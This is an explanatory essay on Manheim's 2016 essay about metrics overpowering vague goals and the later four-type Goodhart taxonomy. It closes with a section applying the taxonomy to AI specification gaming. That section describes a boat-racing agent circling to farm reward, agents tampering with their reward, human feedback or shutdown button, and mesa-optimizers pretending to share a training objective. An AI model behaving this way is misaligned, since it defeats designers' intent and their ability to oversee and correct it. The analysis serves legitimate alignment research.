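# David Manheim's "Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals" and its place in the debate on Goodhart's law

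## What the 2016 essay says

*Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* is an essay on management that David Manheim published on the blog Ribbonfarm in September 2016. Its main claim is that "without specific and well-specified goals, metrics take over". A metric, in Manheim's usage, is a measurement that people use to make decisions or hand out rewards. An underspecified goal is one that its holder has only roughly worked out, and Manheim thinks most people and organisations have such goals. These goals often do no harm, but they cause problems when something easy to count determines what everyone does, because nobody has said clearly enough what they wanted instead.

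The essay is about startups, bureaucracies and Manheim's own Twitter account, and does not discuss AI alignment. It belongs to the literature on Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Manheim's 2018 paper with Scott Garrabrant on the same subject does discuss AI.

### Measures, metrics and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law originated in the early 1970s, when many central banks adopted money supply targets to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. The economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts this history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will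 tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim quotes a third formulation, by the social scientist Donald T. Campbell, who he thinks probably deserves more of the credit. Campbell held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator is subject to "corruption pressures", and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Manheim calls Goodhart's formulation false, "at least sometimes", and thinks laws of this kind leave out the identifiable causes of the collapse Goodhart describes and the corruption Campbell describes.

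He had begun discussing those causes in June 2016 in *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, and the September essay is its sequel. He argued there that measurement replaces intuition, which is often wrong, and trust, which people often misplace, and that it makes complex systems simple enough to manage. He thinks the world has benefited from it on the whole. But a measure only describes, and it becomes a metric when someone uses it to make a decision. A test score, for example, is a measure of learning until a school uses it to decide who graduates. What the number leaves out then begins to matter. It reduces many dimensions to one and carries no information about causes, and people come to treat it as the thing it stood for. Manheim gives the example of two consecutive statistics courses. Grades in the first predict grades in the second well, but if a department raises first-course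 grades by marking leniently, second-course grades won't improve, because the students have learned no more than before.

### The examples

The essay's most detailed example is Twitter. Manheim used the site for amusement and to meet people worth talking to, but he had not decided what he was trying to achieve, and he drifted towards whatever the site counted: followers, retweets, views and "engagements". These mostly agreed with what he would have liked. Then he posted some links to his own work and noticed that engagement was much higher when he attached a screenshot of an interesting quotation. The analytics showed that people were clicking on the picture to read it and not following the link, so the screenshot was raising engagement "at the expense of people actually reading the thing". He also noticed that snarky remarks got likes and retweets but started few conversations with the people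 he wanted to reach, and probably made his account less useful to those people.

This case is valuable because it involves only one person. The metric changed what Manheim did even though there was no employee chasing a bonus and no conflict of interest. The case also narrows the meaning of "underspecified". Manheim did have a goal, since he could tell that the screenshots were counterproductive as soon as he saw the figures, but he had not put it into a form that could influence him as much as a running count did.

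The startup example brings in other people's goals. In March 2016, Manheim had argued in *Go Corporate or Go Home* that small companies rely on flexibility and large ones on legibility, meaning a structure that managers can understand from a distance. The founders of a tiny firm can keep track of the whole company and promote someone as soon as they see that person is ready. That stops working at about the size where managers no longer know everyone, and the company then needs org charts, performance reviews and metrics. The September essay is about how this change affects the founders' vision. Most recruits want a large payout or a stable job, and investors want returns. The founders have to delegate, and they replace trust with metrics.

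Manheim takes his example from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which a company with a compression algorithm sets out to build a cloud-based machine-learning tool but, under outside pressure, ends up making a product called "the box". The example fits his thesis only loosely, because the founders knew what they wanted to build but were overruled by more powerful people who wanted something else. Manheim partly concedes this when he attributes the outcome to goals that were underspecified "(or under-communicated)".

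Salespeople, by contrast, have a clear metric, and Manheim thinks it works rather well. Commission on sales, adjusted for profitability, closely matches what the company wants from its sales staff. But they promise customers extra features at low prices, and the engineers then have to deliver an inferior product. So a metric can fit one team's goal closely and still do harm if nothing comparably strong protects the goals of the rest of the firm.

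Manheim's last example is the organisation that resembles Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He thinks most organisations, especially ineffective ones, work this way, with rules that change at the whim of whoever is in charge. Decision theory explains how to choose the option that best serves a goal, so it suits chess, where everyone agrees that the goal is checkmate. It doesn't help these organisations, because in Calvinball, where the score might be "Q to 12", nobody can tell who is winning. Staff still have to justify their jobs, and metrics are the easiest way to do it. This gives them a reason to favour metrics that has nothing to do with bonuses, and Manheim thinks it pulls even people who share the company's aims away from those aims.

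Manheim supports his argument with anecdotes and organisational theory. One anecdote rests on a single Twitter account and another on a television plot, and he refers readers to *Dilbert* cartoons for the quarrel between sales and engineering. The examples make the mechanism easy to recognise, but they don't show how common it is, and in none of them did anyone test whether a clearer goal would reduce the metric's influence.

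### What "overpowered" means

Gamers call a character overpowered when nothing else in the game can balance it, and Manheim uses the word similarly. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule for fiction writers that nobody can make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star. A metric is strong relative to a vague goal because it is easy to state, so everyone gets the same instruction and can soon see how they are doing, which a vague goal doesn't allow. When the two conflict, people follow the metric, even if they aren't trying very hard.

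Manheim argues that a metric damages a goal when the metric is clear and the goal is not, however hard people optimize. His own example is his Twitter habit, which was hardly an optimization programme. He thinks people in companies "aren't necessarily against the larger goal" but pursue their own, so the correlation between metric and goal collapses without turning negative. He adds a statistical reason, which became one root of the later taxonomy: a metric can be unbiased in general but biased over the cases people select by maximizing it. His remedy is to strengthen the goal with a mission that acts as "a powerful countervailing force", rather than to tell people to optimize less.

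### The argument from regulation

The essay also makes a more general argument about why metrics fail. A regulator, meaning whoever sets the metric and tries to steer by it, needs a model of the system to control it, but models of complex systems leave things out. The agents inside the system have their own aims and control parts of it, and they can exploit whatever the model omits, especially if they know how the metric works. Employees learn the bonus scheme and drug companies learn what the US Food and Drug Administration requires, and each then looks for the easiest way to satisfy it. Manheim therefore sees Goodhart's law as a version of the principal-agent problem, economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone to act in another person's interest.

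That chain doesn't require a vague goal, because a regulator who knew exactly what they wanted would still have a simplified model that their agents could exploit. Manheim makes a separate point about vagueness. When the target could be any of several outcomes, the metric does little to align the agents, and the system gradually shifts towards what suits them.

For the first step, Manheim relies on the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. He asks the reader to imagine that the regulator's model represents everything correctly, observes that metrics would then work, and writes that this is "exactly what Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved". He takes the theorem to mean that optimal regulation requires perfect prediction of the system, and he equates it with the internal model principle of control theory, but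 neither reading is well supported.

Conant and Ashby considered a system in some state S, a regulator that takes some action R, and an outcome Z that S and R together determine. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measured by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could always do better by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. If the outcomes split 60 to 40 and the shift makes them 70 to 30, entropy falls from about 0.97 bits to 0.88. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. It may still vary between actions that lead to that outcome, but using only one of them gives the same result and is simpler.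 The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

This is a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators might do equally well without being models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the state of the system perfectly, and that a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Thobani gives a simpler example in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. If the ground slopes so that every putt drops into the hole, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's position,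 so it models the hole by Conant and Ashby's definition.

Under the 1970 definition, a good regulator keeps the entropy of outcomes low, which makes them predictable, but predictable outcomes can be bad. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a regulator that could fight a losing battle against litter, with mixed results, or do nothing and reliably leave the streets full of rubbish. By that definition, it would be a better regulator if it did nothing. Others replied that the paper states its definition openly, and that with a suitable choice of outcome variable, pursuing a goal can amount to reducing entropy.

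Wentworth also repaired the theorem. In his version, the regulator receives some information early, has to store what it will need, and learns only later which decision it faces. If storing information uses resources, the regulator must choose optimally, and the possible decisions are varied enough, then what it stores has to be equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to all the states of the system, given what it has seen, and this can properly be called a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof covers only some good regulators. They proved instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial.

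The internal model principle is related to the 1970 theorem but is a different result. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) asked what a controller needs to keep working when the system's parameters shift slightly. They found that it needs feedback of the variable under control and a model, inside the feedback loop, of the dynamics that generate the outside signals the controller must follow or resist. Conant and Ashby instead had in mind a model of the system under regulation. They had also called feedback of errors, which Francis and Wonham found necessary, a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method". Manheim has some excuse for equating the two results. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that the principle "in some sense formalises" the older claim, but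 they add that it needs further assumptions, one of which they find difficult to motivate. Thobani finds the principle's notion of a model stricter than the theorem's, because it requires different states of the outside world to correspond to different states of the controller, which rules out the fixed putter. Thobani still thinks it too permissive, since a bicycle's suspension spring would count as a model.

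Manheim's thought experiment depends on the claim that a complete model is enough to make metrics work, but Conant and Ashby argued the converse, that good regulation requires a model. Their proof also takes the probabilities of the system's states as fixed, or at most slowly changing. In the cases Manheim cares about, the regulator changes those probabilities, because employees behave differently once there is a bonus scheme to study. The theorem therefore does not cover the situation that produces Goodhart's law. Manheim's argument needs only that the metric leaves something out and that somebody inside the system gains by exploiting the omission. He had already made that case in June, using school tests and without relying on a theorem.

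### The remedy

Management writers recommend that companies set what James Collins and Jerry Porras call "big, hairy, audacious goals", with a clear finish line that everyone can work toward. For individual employees, they recommend SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. Manheim thinks a large goal becomes workable when managers divide it into smaller ones, and that the difficulty is keeping the smaller goals from conflicting.

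One way around this problem is to let each part of an organisation work independently. Holacracy, a management model that was new at the time, divides a company into units with defined roles and interfaces, each with its own metrics. Manheim grants that this can work where units really are independent. A shop can sell things well without manufacturing them, and contracts between separate firms let the manufacturer, the distributor and the retailer each keep to a simple task. But he thinks it is only a partial answer, and cites Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist. Bargaining with people, coordinating them and enforcing rules all cost something, and as Manheim tells it, they cost less when handled informally under one management than through contracts that spell out every relationship. Holacracy requires those relationships to be spelled out within the firm, which on Coase's reasoning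 gives "the worst of both worlds". It also requires a complete model of how the units depend on one another, which complex organisations lack. A big, hairy, audacious goal may not even be divisible into independent parts.

Manheim takes his own answer from *Bureaucracy*, a book on government agencies by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. As Manheim reports it, Wilson sorts organisations by whether managers can observe what their front-line staff do and whether they can observe the results. If managers cannot observe one of these, measurements are inexact or rewards are hard to tie to the goal. If they can observe neither, both problems occur, and Manheim gives this as the reason education was such an easy target in his June essay.

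Wilson proposes a mission for such places, a shared understanding that leads staff to act as their head would have acted in their position. A mission can guide staff even when nobody can watch their work. Manheim adds an argument from economics. Citing a theorem by Bengt Holmström, he says that when people divide a fixed pie, no arrangement can be stable, efficient and within its budget all at once. A mission gives them a goal that everyone gains by advancing, so they no longer fight over shares. He thinks a strong enough mission might align people without metrics, but he recommends using both, with goals that staff understand and metrics that support those goals.

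Manheim quotes Wilson's own warning that when an agency's goals are vague, it will be hard to give staff "a simple and vivid understanding" of what they are supposed to do. An organisation with an underspecified goal is therefore badly placed to develop the mission that would protect it from its metrics, which is the weak point in the argument. Manheim thinks managers can fix an unclear mission, unlike complexity, which is sometimes irreducible. He says little about how to do so, beyond suggesting that they might begin by removing obstacles, "clarifying before asking for directions".

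## From the essay to the four kinds of Goodhart failure

The most technical remark in the Ribbonfarm essay is that an unbiased metric, one whose errors average out to zero, can become biased when people maximize it. Manheim gives no figures, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an employee can adopt any of five working styles:

| Working style | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
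| Score on the metric | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| True value to the company | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The scores and the true values have a correlation of 0.4, and both average 3 over the five styles, so the metric is unbiased. But an employee who wants the highest score will choose E, which scores 5 and has a true value of only 2. The company would do better, on average, if the employee picked a style at random. It would do better still if it forbade only the styles that score below 3 and the employee picked at random from the rest, which gives an average value of about 3.7. Forbidding everything below 4 lowers the average to 3.5, and forbidding everything below 5 leaves only E, with its value of 2.

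Manheim adds that making a metric unbiased for people who maximize one thing does not make it unbiased for people who maximize another. Suppose the higher-scoring styles take more effort, and a second employee wants to reach a score of 2 with the least effort. That employee will choose B, which scores 2 but is really worth 3. If the company had subtracted 3 from every score to correct for the first employee, it would value B at −1.

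### Who devised the taxonomy

The essay describes this problem but doesn't sort its causes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, sorted them in a December 2017 post that proposed at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant published *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* in March 2018 and revised it in February 2019. In it, they credit the four categories to Garrabrant, who also writes in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2018), that Manheim "helped write up my taxonomy".

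The paper adds a formal set-up and divides the categories into subtypes. Like the essay, it uses the terms "regulator", "agent" and "metric", whereas Garrabrant's summary in the announcement uses "proxy" and "adversary". But it cites neither the essay nor anything else Manheim had written alone. Its seven references include Garrabrant's post, the original papers by Goodhart and Campbell, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

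### The set-up

Manheim and Garrabrant consider a system with possible states s. The regulator's true goal is a function G(s) that scores how good each state is. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G directly, so it acts on a metric M(s), which also scores each state. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) ≥ c, as the company did when it forbade low-scoring styles. Raising c puts more pressure on the metric. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric collapse.

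A threshold only selects among states already possible. A regulator can also intervene by changing something in the system to raise the metric. Selection alone is enough for regressional and extremal failure, but causal failure requires an intervention. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims.

### Regressional failure

Regressional failure comes from noise. In the model, M = G + X, where M is the score, G is the goal value and X is a normally distributed error. States with high scores tend to have high goal values, but they also tend to have positive errors, so the goal value is predictably lower than the score. Suppose G and X are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the variation in the scores then comes from the goal and half from noise, so the best estimate of the goal value is half the score. A score of 4 predicts a goal value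 of 2, and a score of 6 predicts 3.

In the MIRI announcement, Garrabrant uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental of the effects and say that nobody can avoid it, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal at the extremes. It is also mild in this model, because the expected goal value keeps rising with the score. A regulator who picks the highest score still makes the best available choice, but will find the result less good than the score suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects the overestimate. In this model, the correction is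 to halve every score.

One reader doubted that this was Goodhart's law at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that if taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, height is as good a measure among the very tall as among everyone else. Selecting on height has not made an already imperfect measure any worse, so nothing has collapsed. The reader would prefer to keep the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

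Manheim did not answer this argument directly in his reply. He referred the reader to the 2018 paper, which he said had drawn a clearer connection to the way "tails come apart", meaning that when two traits are correlated, the most extreme cases of one are usually not the most extreme cases of the other. He also suggested that his later posts on optimization might clarify how regressional failure differs from extremal failure. The paper partly concedes the point in a footnote, which says that its categories "do not match what was originally discussed" under names such as Goodhart's law.

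In the example with normal noise, the correlation between score and goal does weaken, from about 0.71 over all states to about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores. This happens because those scores are close together, while the uncertainty about the goal at any given score is as large as before. The reader knew that correlations fall in this way and did not think Garrabrant meant this. But Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists it first among the problems with metrics, writing that a correlated metric will "inevitably be less closely correlated" once people select for high values. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a weaker correlation counts as a failure when the expected result is still improving.

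The reader's case also depends on the kind of noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Long-tailed discrepancies, where very large errors are rare but not negligible, make optimization more likely to be counterproductive.

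A crude variation on the earlier example shows why. Suppose one measurement in a thousand has a fault that adds 100 points. A score of 4 still predicts a goal value of 2, but a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a fault and predicts a goal value of 0, no better than a random pick. The regulator would do better to choose the option that scored 4, although the error is still pure noise. So regressional failure is harmless to the goal only when the errors are distributed so that a higher score still predicts a higher goal value.

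### Extremal failure

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two subtypes.

In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned only an approximation to it. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" writes the metric as the goal plus an error term that is small where the data were collected. This often happens in machine learning when someone fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms looked negligible. Suppose the value of some activity is really x − x²/20, but all the observations lie between x = 0 and x = 1. Within that range, the straight line "value equals x" is never wrong by more than 0.05. A regulator who trusts it will push x as high as possible, but the true value peaks at 5 when x is 10 and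 falls back to zero when x is 20.

In a change of regime, the relationship between M and G changes beyond some point. The model is G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a. A regulator could learn the relationship up to a perfectly and still go wrong above it. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design speed, so that the same reading goes with more damage than before. The basketball example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, whose height was due to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

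*Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and treats extremal failure as more frightening because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Style E in the opening example shows such a change. The true value rises with the score from A to D, so someone who had seen only those four styles would have no reason to expect that E was worth 2.

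### Causal failure

A regulator who intervenes can break the relationship that made the metric useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one area slows the wind, so the model no longer applies. This can happen even if the regulator was not uncertain or mistaken about anything beforehand.

The paper describes three kinds of intervention:

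- **Shared cause.** Some factor X affects both the goal and the metric, and the regulator sets X to its maximum. Any correlation that remains comes from the separate errors in the goal and the metric. Suppose students' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, a reason for the correlation weakens. The students are not necessarily worse off, but the teacher can now learn less about one test from the other, and more training of the same kind may achieve less or even do harm.
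- **Intermediary.** The goal affects X and X affects the metric, and the regulator sets X directly. The goal and the metric are then independent. A landlord who judges the warmth of a room by a thermometer on the wall could put a candle under the thermometer. The air around it gets warmer and the reading rises, but the room stays cold.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the metric itself and changes nothing else, like a teacher who alters the grades. Nobody has learned any more, and the grades no longer indicate who has.

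Causal failure requires more than a mistake about causes. If a regulator misunderstands how the metric and the goal are connected but only selects among existing states, the result is regressional or extremal failure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* draws the same distinction and adds that perverse effects may become obvious only after long delays.

### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure requires an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a metric for their own reasons from agents the regulator has given an incentive.

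They name the model of the unprompted agent after Campbell's law. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error, M_R = G_R + X. The agent sees this metric and then selects states by its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, the agent's goal multiplied by the regulator's error. For example, suppose a firm picks suppliers by a quality score, and a broker decides which suppliers the firm sees. The broker wants to place friends, so G_A is positive for friends and negative for rivals. G_A · X is therefore high for friends whom the score overrates and for rivals whom it underrates. The broker puts forward both, so the list looks balanced. But the firm takes the suppliers with the highest scores, who tend to be those with favourable errors, and on this list those are the broker's friends.

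If the error averages zero, the agent's metric is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over all the states. The correlation appears only among the states the regulator selects, so the regulator's own selection serves the agent's goal. This is a more hostile version of the bias the essay mentions, because the agent chooses which states the regulator will find.

Cobra effects are the cases that involve incentives. They are named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The reward adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal, so the new goal is G_A + M_R. In a normal cobra effect, the agent then changes another cause of the metric, such as cobra breeding, that the regulator had not observed or had treated as constant. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, as a surgeon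 whose pay depended on survival rates could do by accepting only the healthiest patients. The survival rate would then no longer indicate skill, even though the surgeon had changed nothing about how patients recover.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal from adversarial failure by who acts. If a teacher alters grades, the failure is causal when the teacher is the regulator and adversarial when the teacher is an agent in someone else's system. The reader who objected to the regressional category also found the adversarial one too broad, and was uneasy that it refers to agents when the rest of the taxonomy is largely statistical. Manheim accepted in the same reply that this category needed more work. He had since argued in another paper that misaligned goals or poor coordination cause every failure involving several agents, and that a single agent could also produce each of these failures.

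### Where the essay's cases fit

Manheim's Twitter screenshots are closest to causal failure. As the regulator of his own account, he intervened in a way that raised only the metric. The fit isn't exact, because metric manipulation leaves the goal unchanged, whereas the screenshots reduced the number of people who clicked his links. His snarky remarks could be either regressional or causal failure. If he had posted remarks of every kind and then favoured the kind that got the most likes, he would have been selecting on a metric with two causes, interest and snark, which the paper treats as a worse form of regressional failure. If he had added snark to get likes, that would have been an intervention, and so closer to causal failure.

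Employees who chase bonuses are an adversarial case, specifically a cobra effect, because the company created the incentive. The same applies to the essay's drug manufacturers and to companies that study environmental regulations to minimize the probability and cost of fines.

The salespeople are harder to classify. Their commission serves the sales department's goal well, so by that standard there is no failure. Judged by the whole company's goal, their promises of extra features are a cobra effect, because the commission scheme did not account for salespeople raising sales by promising more. The classification depends on whose goal G represents, which the 2018 paper settles at the start by assigning G to the regulator. The story from *Silicon Valley* doesn't fit any of the four kinds, because no metric in it stopped tracking anything.

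### The missing vague goal

The 2018 paper describes how metrics fail much more precisely than the essay does, but its taxonomy also leaves out the underspecified goals of the essay's title. Manheim and Garrabrant allow that the regulator may not know G well enough to act on it, but they assume that G exists and gives every state a number. All four kinds of failure are ways for a metric to diverge from G. In the opening example, G is the row of true values. If the company had never decided whether it preferred fast work or careful work, nobody could fill in that row, and the metric would have nothing to correlate with. The organisations that Manheim compared to Calvinball are in this position.

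Manheim brought that condition back in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, whose references include both the essay and the 2018 paper. Two of the four problems it names, imperfect correlation and the misuse of correlation, largely overlap with the taxonomy. The other two are close to the essay's own pair: people use whatever is easy to measure, and their goals may be confused or incoherent. Manheim's example of easy measurement is nutrition research, where total fat intake was simple to record and understand but misleading, because different fats have different effects. His example of incoherence is a committee whose members want incompatible things, so there may be no metric that correlates positively with all their goals. He notes that Goodhart and Campbell both implicitly assumed a goal that was "coherent and understood".

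He also briefly restates the essay's thesis, writing that the temptation to settle for easy measurements is "especially common given incoherent (or under-specified) goals" because people lose sight of the purpose. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Garrabrant and Abram Demski for prompting his initial interest in Goodhart's law, and Venkatesh Rao for letting him explore the ideas in guest posts on Ribbonfarm. This suggests that Garrabrant had influenced Manheim before the essay appeared, well before they worked on the taxonomy together.

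Manheim's remedies for incoherence are more modest than the mission he recommended in 2016. He proposes structured discussion that leads to a compromise everyone can accept, even if it is nobody's ideal, and warns that metrics based on incompatible goals are often worse than doing nothing. Some of his remedies for gaming also depend on a clear goal. A company can keep its metric secret so that staff cannot exploit it, which gives them a reason to pursue the company's goal instead if they understand it. If they don't, they have nothing to aim for, and the rewards will seem arbitrary.

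## How the essay and the taxonomy are cited on specification gaming

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it without achieving what they intended. In a well-known example from a boat-racing game, the designers wanted the boat to follow the course and rewarded it for hitting blocks along the way, but the system learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Rudner and Toner (2021) use this example to explain the problem in their policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare this behaviour to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark.

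Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had already published a list of such cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She writes that gaming happens "when the objective is poorly specified". She calls the category somewhat vague, but restricts it to behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor.

She is describing a different fault from Manheim's, though her wording resembles his. The objective in her definition is what the designers write down, which in Manheim's terms is the metric. The boat's designers knew what they wanted, but their reward expressed it badly. Manheim's underspecified goal is vague even to the person who holds it. A company that wants a "helpful" chatbot, but hasn't decided whether that means pleasing users or correcting them, has an underspecified goal before anyone writes a reward.

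### The citation record

Alignment researchers mostly cite the taxonomy. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, has a reference page on *Goodhart's law* that uses Garrabrant's four types to explain why proxies fail. The page, last edited in July 2026, lists more than a hundred posts, including six by Manheim, but not the essay.

Apart from Manheim's own papers, almost nothing seems to cite the essay directly. A blogger quoted its conclusion in 2024 and found its comparison between employees and fictional characters useful for writing fiction. No AI paper or alignment forum post appears to cite it.

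Manheim gradually stopped citing the essay too. The November 2018 version of *Building Less Flawed Metrics* credits the essay for its main claim, that under-specified goals often lead people to measure whatever is most convenient. The January 2020 version keeps the essay in the reference list but cites a 2015 blog post by Nate Soares for the corresponding sentence. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in October 2023 again cites Soares for this claim and leaves the essay out of its 62 references, though it still cites the 2018 taxonomy on how metrics fail in AI.

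A commenter on Krakovna's list suggested that Garrabrant's categories could help sort the AI examples, and that researchers should also study how people game systems. The commenter said humans did this differently from the AI of the time, partly because they were "still smarter", so human cases might show what AI could do later. The commenter was probably Manheim, because the comment recommends "my older blog post on measurement", which fits his June 2016 essay.

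In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, the reader who objected to the regressional category similarly proposes that someone sort Krakovna's list and Wikipedia's examples of perverse incentives into Garrabrant's four types. The reader also compares an AI example with the executives of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who inflated reported earnings to collect bonuses, and asks whether the two belong in the same category.

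### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

In August 2019, Krakovna and her DeepMind colleague Ramana Kumar took on a more abstract version of that project in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019). They matched the four types to the stages at which an objective can go wrong, instead of sorting individual cases. They hoped that a consistent classification would lead to solutions for whole classes of problems, including some that nobody had yet identified.

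They started from an existing scheme with three levels. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective as the designer states it, and the revealed specification is the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Krakovna and Kumar added two more. The model specification is the best proxy that the designer's chosen formalism allows, such as the best possible reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification is the objective as it actually runs on a computer, including the code for the agent and its environment. Each step from one level to the next can introduce an error:

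| Step | What goes wrong | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot fully express what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer states a worse objective than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The system can tamper with its reward through flaws in the set-up | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system does not reliably pursue the objective it runs on | No single type |

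They call the first error regressional because even the best available proxy differs somewhat from the ideal. Unless both have their maximum in the same place, a system that maximizes the proxy will miss the best outcome, because it selects partly for the difference between the two.

Specification gaming belongs to the second step. If the boat strays a little from the course, it misses blocks and loses reward, so following the course is a local maximum, better than any similar behavior. But going in circles earns more, and a system that searches widely enough will find it. The designers assumed that reward would track progress, which is true of ordinary racing but not of circling. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal failure through a change of regime.

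Krakovna and Kumar put side effects at the same step. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on crossing a room, and there is a vase in the way. The robot earns the maximum reward whether it walks around the vase or knocks it over. The intended behaviour gets the top score on the proxy, but so do many others that the designer would dislike. They attribute this to model insufficiency, the kind of extremal failure in which the proxy is too simple.

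Tampering is causal because the system raises the reward in a way that bypasses the goal. In an environment called Rocks & Diamonds, the agent is supposed to deliver diamonds to a goal area. If it can alter the reward function so that rocks count too, it can raise its reward without delivering more diamonds. An agent could also interfere with the human feedback it learns from, or with its shutdown button.

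The last step covers failures of robustness, such as unsafe exploration, in which a system does damage while trying things out. After publishing the post, Krakovna and Kumar moved mesa-optimization to this step too. In mesa-optimization, training produces a system that itself optimizes for something, possibly not what the training rewarded. They think it can be any of the four types. For example, a system that only approximately shares the training objective is a regressional case, and one that pretends to share it is an adversarial case.

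The mapping also groups proposed solutions. For errors in the stated objective, the aim is to make the system take the proxy less literally. One way is quantilization, in which the system picks at random from the options that score well instead of always taking the highest. Another is to penalize large impacts on the world, in case the designer left something like the vase out of the objective. For tampering, the solutions change the causal structure so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with its reward.

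Krakovna and Kumar find the fit poor in two places. They are unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal failure, because a badly chosen formalism can be systematically wrong. If a cleaning robot's formalism can't represent noise, even the best reward function can't penalize the robot for being deafening, and that failure looks more like a side effect than a small random error. Adversarial failure also has no step of its own, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal. Krakovna at first placed it near the revealed specification but later changed her mind.

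The boat example also shows that the classification depends on whom one counts as an agent. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the boat's circling could count as adversarial. It would be a cobra effect, with the designers as the regulator and the boat as an agent whose only goal is the metric. Krakovna and Kumar keep the adversarial label for agents with a different goal of their own, and treat the boat as part of the designers' optimization. The mechanism is the same on both accounts, because an agent in a cobra effect can cause an extremal failure just by selecting.

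Like the 2018 paper, the mapping leaves out vague goals, because its highest level, the ideal specification, is a perfect description of what the designer wants. A company that hasn't decided what "helpful" means has no ideal specification, so its problem arises before the first step in the table.

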